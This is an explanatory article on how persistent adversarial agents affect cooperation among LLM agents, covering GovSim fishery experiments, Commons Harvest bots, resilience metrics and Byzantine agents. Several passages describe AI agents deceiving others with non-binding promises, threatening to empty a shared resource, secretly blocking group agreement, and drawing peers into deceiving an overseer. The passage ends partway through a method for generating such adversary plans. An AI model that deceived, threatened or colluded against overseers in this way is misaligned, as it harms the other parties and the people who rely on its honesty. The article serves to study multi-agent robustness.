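# Adversarial agents inside AI populations: what persistent defection does to cooperation

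## What a persistent adversary is and what it tests

A persistent adversary is an agent that behaves harmfully throughout an experiment, for example by defecting, lying, sabotaging or cheating. Researchers place one or more adversaries in a population, a group of AI agents that share an environment, a resource or a communication channel, to see how much cooperation survives. In most recent work the other members are LLM agents, large language models that choose actions over many steps, usually with a memory and tools. Researchers compare the result with a reference run, which is the same set-up without the adversaries or some other agreed baseline.

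### Four agents and one lake

Suppose four agents fish in a lake that holds at most 120 tonnes. Each round they take their catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to the cap. These rules come from GovSim, a simulation of shared resources that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) presented in *Cooperate or Collapse*; their fishery has five agents and a cap of 100. From a full lake of 120 tonnes, the four agents can take 60 tonnes a round, or 15 each, because the 60 they leave double back to 120. Now suppose one of the four takes 30 tonnes every round.

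| Round | Stock if the others keep taking 15 | Total catch | Stock if the others cut back to 10 | Total catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 75 | 120 | 60 |
| 2 | 90 | 75 | 120 | 60 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 (all that is left) | 120 | 60 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 120 | 60 |

If the other three keep catching their fair share, the lake is empty by the end of round 3. If they cut back to 10 tonnes each from the start, the total catch is 60 again and the lake refills every round. They cannot wait long to cut back, though. At 90 tonnes, they can still restore the lake by catching nothing for one round. At 60, the fourth agent's catch leaves 30, which grows back to 60 only if the others catch nothing. Below 60, the lake cannot recover even if they catch nothing, and at 30 the fourth agent alone can take everything.

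Restraint also leaves the three with less fish than they would catch if everyone cooperated. Over twelve rounds, the length of a GovSim run, the three would catch a total of 540 tonnes if everyone took 15. They catch 360 if they cut back, and 108 if they keep taking 15 and the fish stock collapses (dividing the last 30 tonnes in proportion to what each agent wanted). The fourth agent would catch 180 tonnes by taking its fair share. It gets 360 if the others cut back and 72 if they don't.

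The lake is a social dilemma because each agent gains by taking more, but all do worse if all take more. An agent defects when it benefits itself at the group's expense, which here means taking more than 15. The other three are the ordinary agents, which nobody set up to do harm. They may still turn greedy during the run, and whether they do is a large part of what these experiments measure.

### Harm, greed and error

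An agent might take 30 tonnes because it wants the lake empty, because it wants fish and is indifferent to everyone else, or because it has misunderstood how fast fish breed. The first catch looks the same in all three cases, and the difference shows only in how the agent responds to the others. A selfish agent that looks ahead would stop once it was clear that the others would not give way, because 72 tonnes is less than 180. The mistaken agent would stop once somebody corrected it. Neither reason would persuade the agent that wants harm to stop.

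Computer scientists made similar distinctions long before there were LLM agents, though not always the same ones. In *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) sorted the machines in a shared service into three classes. Altruistic machines follow the protocol even when they would gain by deviating. Rational machines deviate only when they gain by it. Byzantine machines may deviate in any way and for any reason, so this class includes both misconfigured and malicious machines. In *When Selfish Meets Evil*, Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer (2006) distinguished malicious players from selfish ones. They argued that taxes and payments can get selfish players to cooperate, but malicious players ignore incentives, and often the only remedy is to defend against them or keep their number small.

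*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) further divides Byzantine LLM agents into faulty and adversarial ones. Faulty agents follow the agreed procedure but get answers wrong, while adversarial agents do not follow it at all. The other agents cannot tell the two apart. Lee and colleagues describe faulty agents as only temporarily Byzantine, since further rounds of discussion may correct their answers.

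An adversary is persistent if it keeps defecting, whatever its motive. A bot scripted to defect has no motive and never stops. A selfish language model may be talked out of it. Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit, and in one run it made a large first catch, then took less after the others talked to it. *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (2026) uses a more hostile agent, whose hidden goal is to keep the group from ever agreeing. Testing with only one of these agents is not enough to establish "robustness to bad agents".

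### Why persistence matters

If the fourth agent takes 30 tonnes once and then goes back to 15, the lake stands at 90 after the lapse. If all four agents then halve their catch for a single round, 60 tonnes remain and the lake fills again. The group loses 15 tonnes of catch once, because all four together gave up 30 in the repair and the fourth agent had taken an extra 15. If nobody adjusts, this one lapse empties the lake in round 3. A one-off shock therefore tests whether a group notices damage and recovers from it. A standing adversary poses a harder problem, because the three ordinary agents lose 15 tonnes between them in every round that it stays. They have to contain it, exclude it or work around it while still cooperating with one another.

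Ecologists call a brief disturbance, such as a storm, a pulse, and a sustained one, such as a chronic drought, a press. In *Transient dynamics and nonlinear fitness*, Jaggi, Tuljapurkar and colleagues (2026) treat a press as a pulse repeated at every time step. In a simplified version of their argument, a pulse pushes a population a distance *z* from its usual state, and a fraction *q* of any displacement survives each step. After *t* further steps, the displacement from a single pulse is *q*ᵗ*z*, which shrinks towards zero. A press adds another *z* at every step, so the displacement grows as *z* + *qz* + *q*²*z* + … and settles at *z*/(1 − *q*). If half of each displacement survives, the population settles 2*z* from its usual state and stays there while the pressure lasts. The full version replaces *q* with a matrix and holds only for small disturbances.

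A population of language models has shown something close to this. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) had twelve copies of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, repeatedly decide whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert. The agents met in pairs, with instructions that rewarded matching the partner's choice, and each remembered its last five encounters. Some of the twelve were adversaries that always dismissed. With two, four and five adversaries, the honest agents' average probability of dismissing was 0.61, 0.66 and 0.68. When the experimenters replaced six adversaries with fresh honest agents, the average returned to near its old level, and in the main scenario it recovered about as well after 30 rounds of pressure as after 5. Individual runs were less stable than these averages. A related test removed the adversaries without replacing them, and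 counted a population as captured when at least three quarters of its honest agents dismissed for three rounds running. All four populations left the captured state, but all four later fell back into it.

Recovery in the alert task does not imply recovery in the lake. Each round of the alert task presents the same alert again, so past mistakes affect later rounds only through the agents' short memories. In the lake, past mistakes reduce the stock itself, and below 60 tonnes the length of exposure determines the outcome. Some experiments combine the two kinds of disturbance. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025), for example, paired a bot that over-harvested without pause with the removal of apples from the shared trees at intervals.

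### Three kinds of loss

An adversary can harm a population in three ways. It can do damage directly, it can lead ordinary agents to withdraw cooperation they would otherwise have given, or it can lead them to copy its bad behaviour.

Direct damage is the easiest to count. When the three fishers cut back to 10 tonnes, their whole loss is the extra 15 tonnes the fourth agent takes each round.

Withdrawal is harder to judge, because it is often sensible. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), four agents can catch a stag only if all four hunt it, while any of them can catch a hare alone. A scripted adversary promises to hunt stag and always hunts hare. In the first round of one trial, it earned 3 points and the others earned nothing. An ordinary agent running on the model Mixtral then reasoned that another stag hunt "would risk getting 0 points", switched to hare, and never went back in the remaining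 three rounds. It was right, because the group could not catch a stag with the adversary present. Withdrawal does harm of its own when agents keep it up after the adversary is gone, or when they also withdraw from agents that would have cooperated.

Copying can do the most damage. If all four fishers take 30 tonnes, the lake is empty after one round. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes this pattern in shared-resource experiments, where one agent's over-extraction often leads others to take more, which depletes the resource even faster. The drift that Magistrali and Shani measured is also copying, though their agents were told to match their partners, and the alert was a borderline case that was not clearly wrong to dismiss.

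An agent's actions alone may not show whether it is withdrawing from cooperation or copying the adversary. The Mixtral agent ended up doing exactly what the adversary did, but for a defensive reason. Its written reasoning gives some evidence of its motive. A firmer test is to remove the adversary and see whether the other agents resume cooperating.

### Four choices in every test

The experimenter first chooses whether the adversary will be a script, a language model with a hostile prompt, or an agent trained to do harm. A script takes few resources and behaves identically in every run, and other agents cannot persuade it to change course, but it cannot look for weak points. The adversaries in *Byzantine Cheap Talk* bypass the language model and return the same two answers each round. A model with a hostile prompt can improvise, but it may behave less harmfully than instructed. An agent trained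 by trial and error can find weaknesses that its designers had not thought of, so withstanding one is stronger evidence of a group's robustness than withstanding a script.

The number of adversaries also matters, and its effect need not be gradual. In the lake, one agent taking 30 tonnes leaves 30 for the other three. Two such agents take the entire sustainable catch, so the other two can preserve the lake only by catching nothing. With three, the lake is overfished even if the fourth agent catches nothing. Where agents hear only from their neighbours, the adversaries' positions matter too, so Lee and colleagues limit how many Byzantine neighbours each agent has rather than how many Byzantine agents the whole population contains.

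The third choice concerns what the ordinary agents know and what they can do about it. Moscibroda and colleagues analysed a game in which each computer on a network either pays for anti-virus software or risks infection from unprotected neighbours. Malicious players falsely claim to be protected. Selfish players who don't know that these liars exist underestimate their own risk. If they know how many liars there are but not where, and prepare for the worst, they may protect themselves so much more readily that the group does better than it would with no liars. This is a theorem about perfectly rational players, and language models may react differently, but it shows that telling agents about an adversary can turn its effect from harmful to helpful. It also matters whether agents know one another's reasons. In one of Magistrali and Shani's scenarios, adversaries raised the honest agents' dismissal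 probability by 0.21 when honest agents could see only each other's actions, but had almost no effect when honest agents could also read each other's reasons.

What agents can do matters as much as what they know. The fishers in the worked example can only keep their catch the same, reduce it or copy the fourth agent. If they could bar that agent from the lake, they could take 20 tonnes each, more than they took when all four cooperated.

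Finally, the experimenter has to define loss and choose a baseline to measure it against. With no adversary present, the best model that Piatti and colleagues (2024) tested sustained its resource for the full twelve months in only 53% of runs, so a collapse with an adversary present is little evidence by itself that the adversary caused it. *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by scoring a disturbed run against a reference run, which need not be ideal.

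Deciding whose welfare to count is harder. Moscibroda and colleagues leave malicious players out of the total, since those players could otherwise lower it by hurting themselves. Many measures for AI populations include everyone. Under GovSim's formulas, the fishers who cut back to 10 have full survival and 100% efficiency because the total catch is unchanged, though the three ordinary agents have lost a third of their income. Only the equality score changes, falling from 1 to 0.75. But Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues also saw equality dip slightly when agents could communicate, and thought this was probably because the agents had restricted the greedy bot's access to the apples. A fall in equality can therefore mean either that the adversary is exploiting the group or that the group has contained it.

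### The 2025 report on multi-agent risks

Hammond and colleagues' survey of these dangers, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation in February 2025, sorts failures by what the agents want and whether outsiders want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. In conflict, the agents have different goals, and some could have done better without anyone doing worse. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, such as price-fixing.

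The survey by Hammond and colleagues covers planted adversaries under multi-agent security, one of its seven risk factors, and notes that security failures can lead to any of its three types of failure: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. An over-harvester in a commons produces conflict. A saboteur in a team with a single task can leave the rest miscoordinated, and a cheater that draws its colleagues into deceiving an overseer produces something like collusion. Hammond and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, security testing of the leading models covered only individual systems. The tests they called for include one of how well cooperation between networked agents holds up when some of them are malicious.

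## A bot that over-harvests without pause: Commons Harvest

One of the simplest persistent adversaries is a bot that eats whatever it can reach. Since 2024, researchers at the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá have placed such bots in Commons Harvest, a simulated orchard, alongside trained agents, GPT-4 agents and, later, people. They also devised a score to measure how well a population withstands disruption.

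### How the orchard works

Commons Harvest belongs to Melting Pot, a suite of more than 50 small worlds for testing how AI agents behave towards one another. Players move around a grid and earn one point for each apple they eat. An eaten apple can grow back, and the chance of this at each step depends on how many apples are within two cells of the empty spot. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) gives the chances below. The average waits are calculated from these chances, assuming the number of nearby apples doesn't change.

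| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.025 | 40 steps |
| 2 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 steps |
| 0 | 0 | never |

In a simplified example, a tree has eleven apples, each within range of all the others. If the players leave three apples, each of the eight empty spots has a 0.025 chance of growing an apple per step, and the first new apple appears after about 5 steps. If they leave one, each of the ten empty spots has a 0.001 chance, and the first new apple takes about 100 steps. If they eat the last one, the tree stays bare for the rest of the run. The lake in the earlier example was a single stock that the agents could lose all at once, but the trees in an orchard are depleted separately, so a group can lose some to a greedy player and still live off the others.

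A player alone in the orchard has no reason to eat a tree's last apple until the run is nearly over. But if there are other players, one of them may eat that apple, so each player gains by taking it first.

Players can also "zap" one another with a short beam that puts the target out of play for a few steps. Zapping and standing in the way are the only means of restraining a greedy player. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes how agents used the beam in earlier work with reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error on rewards. The agents first explored, then stripped the orchard, and finally learned to knock competitors out so that those still in play could harvest the regrowing apples. This exclusion, rather than any choice to eat less, kept the orchard alive.

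Melting Pot includes two tests with over-harvesting bots. In each, five agents under test share an open orchard with two bots, which zap readily in one test and never in the other. The bots were trained by reinforcement learning and earned points only for apples, so they learned to collect apples for themselves, unlike the attackers that other researchers train specifically to hurt a team. According to Agapiou and colleagues, the five agents must both harvest sustainably and zap the bots whenever the bots come too close to a tree. Melting Pot scores only the five, so the score doesn't fall when the bots get fewer apples.

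### GPT-4 agents and the selfish player

The Bogotá researchers first put LLM agents into this orchard in early 2024, in *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues, 2024). Each agent had a memory and separate steps for planning, reflecting and acting. GPT-4 chose the actions and GPT-3.5 handled most of the other tasks. In one scenario, two such agents faced two of the zapping bots, which moved once for every two moves an agent made. The bots still ate more on average, but in half of the ten runs at least one agent beat a bot. In those runs, the agents found trees more easily than the bots did and tended to attack anyone harvesting from the same tree.

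Other runs had no bots but varied the agents' instructions. Agents told to be cooperative earned the least, even compared with those told to be selfish, because they rarely used the beam. Mosquera and colleagues concluded that the models equated cooperation with not attacking, even where attacking might be the only way to stop an uncooperative player. When the experimenters announced at the start that one of the three agents, Pedro, was entirely selfish, the other two aimed 86% of their attacks at him, so the models would act against a defector once told which agent it was. It is less clear whether they could have identified one themselves, because they showed little understanding of the orchard in general and moved towards a tree's last apple about equally often whatever their instructions.

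### Scoring cooperative resilience

In their 2024 paper, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues defined cooperative resilience as how well a group, whether its members are people, machines or a mixture, can foresee threats to its joint welfare, get ready for them, withstand them, recover afterwards and change in response. They did so because counting apples eaten does not show whether a group resisted a disruption, recovered from it or collapsed slowly.

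The score starts from an indicator of welfare for which higher is better, such as the number of apples in the orchard. The experimenters record it over time in a disturbed run, *P*(*t*), and in a reference run, *R*(*t*). They then mark three moments: *t*ᵢ, when the disruption begins; *t*_f, when the indicator reaches its lowest point; and *t*ᵣ, when the recovery period ends. The failure profile *F* compares the two runs during the decline:

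*F* = ∫*P*(*t*)d*t* / ∫*R*(*t*)d*t*, with both integrals running from *t*ᵢ to *t*_f.

The recovery profile *G* is the same ratio taken from *t*_f to *t*ᵣ. If the disturbed orchard held 60% as many apples as the reference orchard during the decline, *F* is 0.6. Writing Δ*t*_f for the length of the decline (*t*_f − *t*ᵢ) and Δ*t*ᵣ for the length of the recovery (*t*ᵣ − *t*_f), the score for the indicator is

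*J* = (*t*ᵢ + *F*·Δ*t*_f + *G*·Δ*t*ᵣ) / (*t*ᵢ + Δ*t*_f + Δ*t*ᵣ).

The denominator adds up to *t*ᵣ, the whole time covered, so *J* is an average over that time in which each step before the disruption counts as 1, each step of the decline as *F* and each step of the recovery as *G*. Suppose a disruption begins at step 50, the low point comes at step 100 and the recovery period ends at step 250, with *F* = 0.6 and *G* = 0.8. Then *J* = (50 + 0.6 × 50 + 0.8 × 150) / 250 = 200/250 = 0.80. A run identical to its reference scores 1, and a run that performs better than its reference can score above 1.

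When several disruptions follow one another, the method combines the scores for successive events. It averages them and multiplies the average by one plus the change from the first to the second, keeping the result between 0 and 1. A group that scores 0.6 and then 0.8 receives 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84, while one that scores 0.8 and then 0.6 receives 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The rule is meant to favour groups that learn from a disruption, but it also ranks the improving group above one that scored 0.8 both times. Some of the study's odder results may come from this step. For example, trained agents scored higher after three mild removals of apples than after two, which Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues attribute to the method's credit for improvement.

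The last step combines the four indicators (apples per agent, living trees per agent, equality of consumption and a measure of hunger) with a harmonic mean, which is the number of indicators divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 have an ordinary mean of 0.675, but their harmonic mean is 4 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.8 + 1/0.7 + 1/0.3) = 0.56. A group therefore cannot make up for destroying its trees by sharing the last few apples fairly.

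The group's December 2025 paper gives *F* and *G* as the integral of the ratio *P*/*R* instead of the ratio of two integrals. The printed formula cannot be right, because the ratio is 1 throughout an undisturbed run, so its integral is the number of steps. With the times used above, *F* would be 50, *G* would be 150, and the score would be (50 + 50² + 150²)/250 = 100.2 instead of 1. The same paper says that a score of 1 means the run matches its baseline. That is true of the 2024 definition but not of the printed formula, so the 2024 definition is the one to use.

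Dividing each printed integral by its duration would also fix the formula, but the result can differ from the 2024 definition. Suppose the reference orchard holds 60 apples for half the period and 10 for the other half, while the disturbed one holds 30 and then 20. The ratio of the integrals is 50/70, or 0.71. The average of the ratios is (0.5 + 2)/2, or 1.25, because the disturbed orchard holds twice as many apples as the nearly empty reference in the second half. Both fixes give the same value for the 2025 results because that study compares every run with a constant baseline.

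### Bots that came and went

The 2024 study tested a population of agents trained by reinforcement learning and a population of GPT-4 agents with the architecture that Mosquera and colleagues had built. The reinforcement learning agents received one point of reward per apple and trained without bots. In the main test with adversaries, two over-harvesting bots entered at step 100 and stayed for 25, 50 or 75 steps. For the GPT-4 agents, which acted in turns, the bots entered in round 10 and stayed for 5, 10 or 15 rounds.

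Resilience scores fell in both populations the longer the bots stayed. The GPT-4 agents scored higher than the trained agents at all three durations, although the trained agents generally did better in a separate test in which apples disappeared without any bots. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues explain this reversal by what happened after the bots left. In the trained population, the number of apples continued to change at the same rate as before, as though the agents had kept to their old harvesting policy. In the GPT-4 population, the number moved back towards the reference run, which they interpret as a change of strategy in response to the bots.

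That reading is plausible but uncertain. The number of apples would fall more slowly after the two bots left even if no agent changed its behaviour, because the bots were no longer harvesting. The curves shown average five episodes for one duration in each population. A direct test would have counted the apples each ordinary agent took before, during and after the visit. The higher score also doesn't mean that GPT-4 agents kept more apples, because the study scored each population against its own reference run. GPT-4 agents harvested quickly in any case, and a population with a poor reference run has less to lose when bots arrive.

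### A bot that never left

In the December 2025 study, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues compared GPT-4 agents with people. The orchard had six trees and at most 64 apples, and a single bot over-harvested from it steadily throughout every episode. Each episode also had one, two or three sudden shocks, in which every apple on a tree with more than one apple had a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of vanishing. Combining the number of shocks with their severity gave nine scenarios, which every group played in the same order, from the mildest to the harshest.

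People controlled their characters by keyboard and, like the agents, saw only their surroundings. They were told to collect as many apples as possible and warned that a tree would disappear once its last apple was gone. GPT-4 received a written description of its surroundings. After each scenario, it answered twenty questions about what had happened, ten fixed and ten generated from its record of play, and saved the lessons as memories for later scenarios.

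Half of the groups could communicate. People sent ten-second voice messages, and GPT-4 agents wrote messages of up to 50 words. Each message had to be one of six types, such as sharing information, proposing a joint strategy or making an agreement.

People scored higher than GPT-4 agents throughout, and people's scores stayed high as the shocks became more frequent and severe. Talking improved their scores only modestly. GPT-4 agents that could not communicate did much worse with each step up in difficulty, despite their memories of earlier scenarios. Agents that could communicate scored higher at every level of disruption and did well in several intermediate scenarios, but they still did badly when shocks were both frequent and severe.

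The most likely reason for the gap is that people spared the last apple on a tree while GPT-4 agents took it. Both obtained apples at similar intervals, but people left more apples and trees standing, which suggests this difference. Elaborate bargaining was not the reason, since proposals for joint action and explicit agreements were rare in both populations. Most messages reported what the sender could see, though people asked more questions and GPT-4 agents more often announced their own plans.

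A second series of runs lasted 1,000 steps instead of 250, with slower regrowth. Only people took part, because the GPT-4 groups had emptied the orchard before the shorter runs ended. With communication, people scored above 0.79 in all nine scenarios. Without it, their scores dropped noticeably in only one, which combined three shocks with the mildest severity. On average about a quarter of the apples and 60% of the trees remained, or roughly 16 apples on three or four trees. That is more than four apples a tree, enough under Melting Pot's standard rule for an empty spot to regrow at the fastest rate if the others are in range. These runs show that people can keep a poor orchard going beside an over-harvester, but they don't compare people with models over the same period.

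### Why fairness fell when groups contained the bot

Restricting the bot can raise or lower equality. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that such restrictions caused the slight dip in equality among groups that could communicate. Suppose three ordinary players eat 12 apples each, and equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. If the bot eats 24 apples, equality is 0.85. If the others hold it to 12, equality rises to 1, but if they hold it to 3, equality is only 0.83.

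Containing the bot therefore raises equality until the bot's share falls below everyone else's, and lowers it after that. The explanation would hold if groups that talked had pushed the bot well below an equal share, and a table of the bot's catch with and without communication would show whether they did. Equality among the ordinary players alone, the measure Melting Pot's own scoring would suggest, would be 1 in all three cases. Because the combined score is a harmonic mean, its weakest component pulls it down, so counting the bot can also make a group that restrains it look less resilient than it is.

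### How much of the damage did the bot do?

The 2025 paper reports no groups that played without the bot, although its title and design suggest a test of how persistent disruption affects cooperation. People coped better than GPT-4 agents with the bot and the shocks together, but the results do not show how much of the GPT-4 agents' failure the bot caused. Those agents stripped trees themselves and might well have emptied the orchard without the bot.

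The bot and the shocks make each other worse, so subtracting the effect of the shocks would not isolate the effect of the bot. A shock that removes 70% of the apples leaves about three on a tree that had ten, and the tree recovers quickly. If the bot has already thinned the tree to three, the same shock leaves about one, and the apples take a very long time to regrow. Separating the two effects would take four conditions: neither disruption, the bot alone, the shocks alone, and both.

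The baseline makes the scores harder to interpret. To compare the populations, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues took the typical level of each indicator in each of the four groups (people and GPT-4 agents, with and without communication) and used the median of the four values. If both human groups did better than both GPT-4 groups, this median falls between them. A score of 1 means that a group matched the median, even if the disruption harmed it. Part of the human advantage in resilience may simply be that people keep more apples at all times.

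The starting time *t*ᵢ can also distort the score. With the *F*, *G* and durations of the worked example, the score is 0.75 for a disruption at step 0, 0.80 at step 50 and 0.89 at step 250. The damage is the same each time, but a later disruption has more undisrupted steps before it. Scores are therefore comparable only between runs whose disruptions begin at the same time, as the bots' visits did in 2024.

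A bot that is present throughout disrupts every step, so *t*ᵢ ought to be 0. If *t*ᵢ instead marks the first sudden loss of apples, the calculation leaves out everything the bot ate before then. If the bot had halved the average number of apples over the first 50 steps of the worked example, the score would still be 0.80, although the true average over the run would be (25 + 30 + 120)/250 = 0.70. The paper defines the starting point only as the time of the disruption, which could mean either step 0 or the first sudden loss.

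The fixed order of the scenarios is also a problem, because every group faced the harshest conditions last, when it had the most practice. The human groups' flat scores could mean that severe shocks hardly affected them, or that learning made up for the damage. In the 1,000-step runs without communication, scores rose again in some of the harsher scenarios, and Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that people were adapting.

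### Do newer models save the orchard?

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and much better models now exist. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suspected that the weaknesses they saw might extend to other language-model agents built around planning, reflection and memory. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment that gives some evidence. It tested eight models from 2026 in OpenHarvest, a version of the orchard with apples of several colours and stages of ripeness. Agents were not told the value of each kind of apple or its effect on regrowth, and had to discover both over five trials of up to 400 steps. Five copies of the same model played together, without communication.

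No team kept the orchard alive for a full trial. The two GPT-6 models and the five open models stripped it early every time and did not improve with experience. GPT-6 Luna and the open models earned little more than a simple program that eats apples as soon as it can, and GPT-6 Sol did only somewhat better. But the Claude Opus 5.5 agents worked out that they should wait for apples to regrow, and their orchard lasted much longer. They averaged 13.5 points each, against 10.2 for GPT-6 Sol and between 8.3 and 9.3 for the rest. Much of that lead came from eating apples at their most valuable stage. Dividing points by the average value of an apple suggests that each Claude agent ate about 16 apples, while the agents in other teams ate about 14.

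Even this restraint weakened. The Claude orchard lasted longest in the second trial. From the third trial on, the agents, all copies of the same model, concluded in nearly all their notes that saving apples was not worthwhile because others would take them.

Guo and colleagues then put one Claude agent in a team with four different models. The four had no instructions to do harm, but they were greedy enough to act much like the Bogotá bots. The team emptied the orchard as fast as the greedy teams had, and Claude earned no more than the other models. In its notes from one run, Claude wrote, "Apples held back mostly go to others," and in another, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast." It had the beam, but using it helped little. "Zapping E once or twice did not stop it," it wrote. As with the Mixtral agent in the stag hunt, the notes show a defensive motive.

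The outcome was different in a companion game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a shared river. One Claude agent kept cleaning while two of the other models nearly stopped, and the team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude one, though Claude's own return was much lower. A lone cooperator can do work that others neglect, because they cannot easily undo it, whereas in the orchard it contributes by leaving apples uneaten, and the next player can eat them.

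Guo and colleagues also ran the kind of comparison that the 2025 study lacks. They instructed five copies of GPT-6 Luna to care either about the group or only about themselves, and varied the number of cooperators from none to five. An agent earned more by defecting no matter how many of the others cooperated, so the orchard is a social dilemma for a current model. The experiment also shows that researchers can vary a population one defector at a time while holding everything else fixed.

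The GPT-4 result therefore extends in part to current models, since teams of much stronger models also exhaust the orchard when they cannot communicate, and most do so quickly. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) similarly describes self-defeating, excessive withdrawals by four LLM agents that share a renewable electricity reserve, with no planted adversary. But communication gave GPT-4 agents their largest gains, and the OpenHarvest agents could not talk. The OpenHarvest agents also had to learn hidden rules, and each model played only three versions of the orchard. These studies do not test whether current models that can talk would identify an over-harvester and jointly shut it out, as people seem to have done.

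### Training agents to be resilient

Another approach is to change the rewards used to train agents by reinforcement learning. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) used the resilience score to design these rewards. Their orchard was a small 8-by-8 grid with two agents and one tree of 16 apples. They recorded 500 runs in which the agents moved at random and lost some of their apples halfway through, and ranked the runs by resilience. They then searched for a reward function that gave higher totals to the more resilient runs.

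The method compares runs in pairs. If run A was more resilient than run B, the candidate function should give A a total reward at least a set margin above B's. Any shortfall counts as an error, and the search adjusts the function to minimize the sum of these errors. The agents never receive the resilience score. In the most successful version, each agent received the learned reward plus a reward for the apples it ate.

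Resilience alone was a poor target. Several candidate rewards produced high scores by making agents so cautious that they preserved the apples but ate very few. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues therefore chose among 27 configurations by also considering how much the agents ate, how often they took the last apple and how consistent the results were. High resilience scores elsewhere could have the same cause, so they are best read alongside the number of apples eaten.

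In tests of up to 5,000 steps, the chosen version faced three disruptions: a loss of apples, a spell of slower regrowth, and 150 steps during which one agent moved at random. Its agents ate the last apple in 13.2% of 500 episodes, far less often than agents trained in the usual way. They also ate more in total, and their orchard lasted longer. They were significantly more resilient than agents rewarded only for eating, but not significantly more resilient than agents trained with QMIX, an established method for teaching agents to act as a team.

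A larger orchard with four agents and three trees gave a similar picture over 50 episodes:

| Measure | Learned reward plus own apples | Own apples only |
|---|---|---|
| Average resilience | 0.889 | 0.814 |
| Average length of episode (maximum 2,000 steps) | 1,923 | 1,450 |
| Apples eaten | 22.9 | 16.7 |
| Episodes in which agents ate the last apple | 6 of 50 | 25 of 50 |

The increases in episode length and consumption were statistically significant, but the difference in resilience was not. (The paper prints the same faulty integrals as the 2025 study, but they would give scores in the hundreds for runs this long, so the error is probably only in the printed formula.) The method also requires a full view of the orchard and the exact moment a disruption begins, and the best reward relied on six features the researchers chose by hand.

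None of these tests included a persistent over-harvester. The agent that moved at random did so for only 3% of a full-length run, and it was faulty rather than greedy. The six features are the number of apples left, each agent's distance from the nearest apple, the difference between those distances, and the density of apples around each agent. None of them tracks who eats the apples, so the learned reward encourages agents to spare apples but doesn't directly encourage them to keep a greedy bot away.

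## One uncooperative negotiator: the GovSim experiments

In GovSim, the simulation behind the lake example, agents can talk freely but cannot stop one another from harvesting, whereas players in the orchard can remove a greedy neighbour from play. GovSim agents can respond to a defector only by trying to persuade it or by harvesting less themselves. Researchers have used GovSim to measure how much damage one hostile negotiator does under these conditions, and have since added votes, penalties and expulsion to see how much cooperation these restore.

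### Harvest first, then talk

The rules match the lake example, with the stock capped at 100 units and up to twelve monthly rounds. Each month, the agents privately choose how much to take. The simulation carries out all their choices at once and reports who took what, and the agents then discuss the result in ordinary language. If the stock falls below 5 units, it collapses and the run ends.

The three scenarios use the same arithmetic. In the fishery, agents catch tonnes of fish. In the pasture, they decide how many sheep to graze, and each sheep eats a hectare of grass. In the pollution scenario, they own factories, and each pallet of goods they produce pollutes 1% of a shared river. The models that Piatti and colleagues tested in 2024 did best in the fishery, perhaps because it has only one quantity to track.

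Most of those models exhausted the resource within about two months, with no adversary present. GPT-4o lasted longest, at 9.3 months on average. When the experimenters prevented the four strongest models from communicating, overuse rose by 22%. Adding a sentence to each agent's memory about what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount lengthened survival by four months on average. The agents rarely used conversation to discipline each other. Only about 1% of their utterances fell into the category that included both punishing others and excusing oneself.

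Piatti and colleagues then gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle into a routine before adding the profit-seeking newcomer. Average survival time fell from 9.3 months to 6.6, and the average gain per agent fell from 66.0 units to 34.8. The share of runs that lasted all twelve months fell from 53% to 33%, but this was a drop from eight runs out of fifteen to five, which chance could easily produce. The newcomer was also a mild adversary, since the others could sometimes persuade it to cooperate.

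### An adversary with a plan

In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues at Amazon Web Services (2026) tried to build a more determined defector. They put one uncooperative agent into a GovSim group of four and gave it one of six behaviours, most of them borrowed from game theory.

| Behaviour | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Greedy exploitation | Takes more than its share |
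| Strategic deception | Makes cooperative promises that don't bind it ("cheap talk"), then defects |
| Threat | Demands a large share and threatens to empty the resource if anyone objects |
| Punishment | Imposes costs on agents that break the rules, even at a cost to itself |
| First-mover advantage | Takes a lot early, so that the others must accept what is left |
| Panic buying | Takes a lot early for fear that the others will do so first |

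A language model told to be greedy may drift back towards politeness after a few rounds. To prevent this, Kulshreshtha and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write the adversary's strategy in four steps. Before the run starts, a generator drafts five plans, each with a message and a harvest for every round. A verifier rejects plans that break the rules of the game or don't fit the chosen behaviour. A scorer rates the rest from 0 to 1 on fit with the behaviour, payoff, difficulty of detection and persuasiveness, and keeps the plan with the highest average. After each round, a refiner makes small changes to the remaining rounds based on what the other agents have said and done.

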